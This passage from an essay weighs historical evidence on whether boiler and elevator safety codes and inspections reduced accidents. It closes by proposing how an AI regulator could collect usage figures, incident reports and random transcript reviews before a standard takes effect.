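Some later changes are easier to separate from the effect of the codes. Electric motors let factories remove their steam engines, which left fewer boilers and fewer people working beside them but did not make each remaining boiler safer. An accident rate per boiler excludes most of that effect. Welding eliminated the riveted lap joint, but ASME did not accept welded boilers until 1931, too late to explain the nineteenth-century fall. Automatic controls should have reduced accidents from low water and excess pressure while having little effect on corrosion.

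The codes also deserve part of the credit for some of these improvements. ASME's first boiler code required larger boilers to have butt joints, in which the plates meet edge to edge under riveted straps, instead of lengthwise lap joints. Engineers already knew butt joints were better, but the code imposed them on manufacturers who would otherwise have kept making the cheaper lap joint.

### Comparisons that can separate the causes

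Steamboats provide the best historical test, because Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a strong one in 1852. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) calculates explosion rates from estimates of how far people travelled on the western rivers. The yearly rate averaged about 17 explosions per billion person-miles in 1831–35, 9 in 1847–51 and 2 in 1853–60. The rate was already falling before the strong law, so a simple before-and-after comparison would give the law too much credit.

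Langlois and his co-authors allowed for this trend, the age of the boats and how crowded they were. The 1852 law, with its pressure limit and yearly water test, still coincided with a drop of about 65 per cent. The 1838 law had no detectable effect. They also repeated the analysis as if the 1852 law had come in 1848 or 1850 and found no effect, as expected if the law caused the drop.

The result is good evidence that specific, enforced rules can work, but other things changed at about the same time. Just before 1852, many boats fitted a separate pump that kept the boilers full while they were docked, which is when most explosions happened. In 1849 the government also printed 10,000 copies of a report on the causes of explosions. The law's apparent benefit also shrank, from an explosion rate 77 per cent below the projected rate in 1853 to one 42 per cent below it in 1860, so the law may partly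 have brought forward improvements that were coming anyway.

Comparing insured boilers with uninsured ones shows an even larger but less reliable difference. Emmott estimated that 90,000 to 100,000 British boilers were insured and inspected, and had about seven explosions a year. The other 50,000 to 60,000, most of them uninspected, had at least 21. Using the middle of each range, about one in 13,600 inspected boilers exploded each year, compared with about one in 2,600 of the others.

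Most of this fivefold difference could exist even if inspection prevented nothing. Careful owners were more likely to buy insurance, and Emmott said that insurers very often refused bad boilers, which left those boilers in the uninsured group. He thought inspection could have prevented only two of the seven explosions in insured boilers, because operators' mistakes caused the other five.

One way around this problem is to look at causes. If inspectors catch corrosion and wear, these should cause a smaller share of explosions in inspected equipment than in uninspected equipment. In Moggridge's list for 1913–14, deterioration caused 11 of 29 explosions in inspected equipment and 5 of 13 in equipment that nobody competent had inspected for years. Both shares are 38 per cent, so the full list shows no benefit from inspection. However, most of the uninspected items were things like pans, presses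 and oven tubes. Among boilers in the ordinary sense, deterioration caused 10 of 21 explosions in the inspected group and all four in the uninspected group. That favours inspection, but four explosions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

From 1902, Britain required factory boilers to be inspected at least once every 14 months. Deaths then fell from 30 a year to 21. The timing is consistent with inspection reducing deaths, but electric motors were also spreading, and the figures include ships and other equipment that the new rule did not cover. Emmott also cited France, where the government required inspection and about one boiler in 3,000 still exploded each year, though French officials may have counted more minor failures.

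American states adopted boiler laws at different times, so a historian could compare explosion rates in early- and late-adopting states. The Locomotive's *Boiler Explosions* lists give the place of each accident. For example, entry 144 for 1889 records a threshing engine boiler that exploded and killed its owner at Grand Forks, in present-day North Dakota. The lists don't give the number of boilers in each state, but census figures for steam power might be an adequate substitute.

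A study comparing states that adopted the boiler code with states that didn't would probably underestimate the code's effect. A manufacturer that redesigned its boilers for Massachusetts would often sell the same design in states without a law, which would make those states safer too. Old lap-joint boilers would also stay in service for decades after a state adopted the code. On the other hand, a state that passed its law after a year with unusually many deaths would probably have had fewer the next year anyway.

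American railways offer evidence on the effect of inspection alone. Congress set safety requirements for locomotive boilers in 1911 and extended them to the whole locomotive in 1915, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones Safety*. *Running Out of Steam* (2007) finds that inspection sharply reduced defects through the 1920s, but at high cost.

The strongest evidence that inspection works comes from workplace safety inspections rather than boiler inspections. California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the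 others, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 per cent. Because the choice was random, careful employers were as likely to be in one group as in the other, so their carefulness can't explain the difference.

The 9.4 per cent effect is much smaller than Emmott's fivefold difference, which suggests that selection explains much of his result. But the two figures measure different things, since an inspector can examine most of what makes a boiler dangerous, while one visit to a factory will miss many hazards. The Californian study also can't show whether the safety rules were good, because both groups had to follow the same ones.

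### Boilers and elevators in recent decades

The National Board's figures for 1992 to 2001 count 23,338 accidents. Most were minor, since the National Board's *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997) explains that an incident need not be a catastrophic failure. The kinds of equipment with the most accidents were the least deadly:

| Equipment | Accidents | Injuries | Deaths | Accidents per death |
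|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-heating boilers | 9,588 | 89 | 5 | 1,918 |
| Water-heating boilers | 6,928 | 92 | 14 | 495 |
| Power boilers | 4,311 | 250 | 44 | 98 |
| Unfired pressure vessels | 2,511 | 289 | 64 | 39 |

The National Board attributed 83 per cent of the accidents, and 60 per cent of the deaths, to human oversight or lack of knowledge. In Moggridge's report, ignorance or neglect by attendants caused only 9 of 68 explosions. Better machines may partly explain the difference, and accidents involving the safety relief valve were the rarest kind in the later figures. But the categories also changed. The National Board counted poor maintenance and low water as human error, while Moggridge would have listed a boiler that rusted through for lack of maintenance under deterioration.

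The board also tracks the violations its inspectors find, nearly 100,000 in about two years, and presents them as evidence of accidents prevented. Finding some of these violations surely did prevent accidents, but nobody knows how many, so the count is a better measure of how much work the inspectors did than of how many people they saved.

Elevators and escalators kill about 30 people a year in the United States and seriously injure about 17,000, according to *Deaths and Injuries Involving Elevators and Escalators* (Center to Protect Workers' Rights, 2006). Elevators account for nearly 90 per cent of the deaths and about 60 per cent of the injuries. Almost half of those killed were installing or repairing elevators or working in or near the shaft. The rest were passengers, some riding at work. Most of the injured are probably passengers, since far more people ride elevators than repair them.

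Manhattan alone averaged 60 elevator deaths a year between 1907 and 1918, about twice as many as the whole country has now. Most of the Manhattan deaths happened at the doorway, a danger that the elevator code's interlock rules address directly. This is stronger evidence for the code than a falling total alone, although automatic doors also arrived in the meantime. Interlocks protect mechanics less, since mechanics often have to work inside the shaft, and that may be why workers account for so many of the deaths that still occur.

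### Records for an AI standard

Nobody can now count the boilers that were in use in 1880, but an AI regulator could start collecting figures before its first standard takes effect. Without a year or two of earlier figures, it could not tell whether a later fall in accidents had begun before the standard.

A regulator would first need to measure how much AI agents are used. Lord Charles Beresford once had Parliament order a report listing the number of boilers of each type and the casualties they caused (Hansard). For AI agents, hours of operation would be a better measure than the number of customers, because one customer may run a single agent and another ten thousand. The hours should be separated by what the agent is allowed to do, such as read files, send messages or spend money. Developers that run models on their own servers already log much of this for billing. For models that anyone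 can download, the regulator would have to rely on surveys.

The accident form matters as much. One of the ten questions on the 1882 form, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, was who had last inspected or insured the boiler. The answers make it possible to compare inspected boilers with uninspected ones. An AI form should record the model, who last evaluated it, and which edition of the standard it followed. It should also separate the immediate failure from the reasons behind it, as the National Board (2018) does on its current form. On that form, a leak at a weld is a primary cause, and a manufacturing error or an improper repair is a contributing one.

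Regulators should also grade each reported incident by severity. British Columbia's safety regulator received 45 reports of boiler, pressure vessel and refrigeration incidents in 2022 and again in 2023, but injuries fell from 27 to 2 (Technical Safety BC's *Annual State of Safety 2023*). The regulator rated only four of the 2023 incidents as major. When a regulator changes its definition of an incident, as AI regulators will, it should keep counting under the old definition for a few years so that the two series overlap.

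Even a perfect reporting form would miss incidents that nobody noticed. A company that improves its monitoring will find more misbehaviour and appear to be getting worse, just as boiler explosions in Britain seemed to increase when owners began reporting burst pipes. To correct for this, outside reviewers could examine a random sample of AI agent transcripts every month, using the same method each time. The share of transcripts showing serious misbehaviour would not depend on how willing the company was to report it.

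The regulator would also need roughly 1,500 incidents in each of the two groups it compares to have a good chance of detecting a 10 per cent fall, about the size of the Californian effect, even if the incidents were independent. At the National Board's rate of 13 deaths a year, collecting 1,500 deaths would take more than a century. A standard's effect on AI catastrophes will therefore be impossible to measure directly, so the regulator will have to measure its effect on smaller failures and judge how closely those are related to catastrophes.

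Six large developers are too few for a randomised trial, but thousands of businesses use their agents. If a government required those businesses to have their agents inspected, it could randomly choose half to be required to start in the first year and the rest in the second. Every business would end up under the same rule, and the first year would provide a fair comparison between businesses with and without required inspections.
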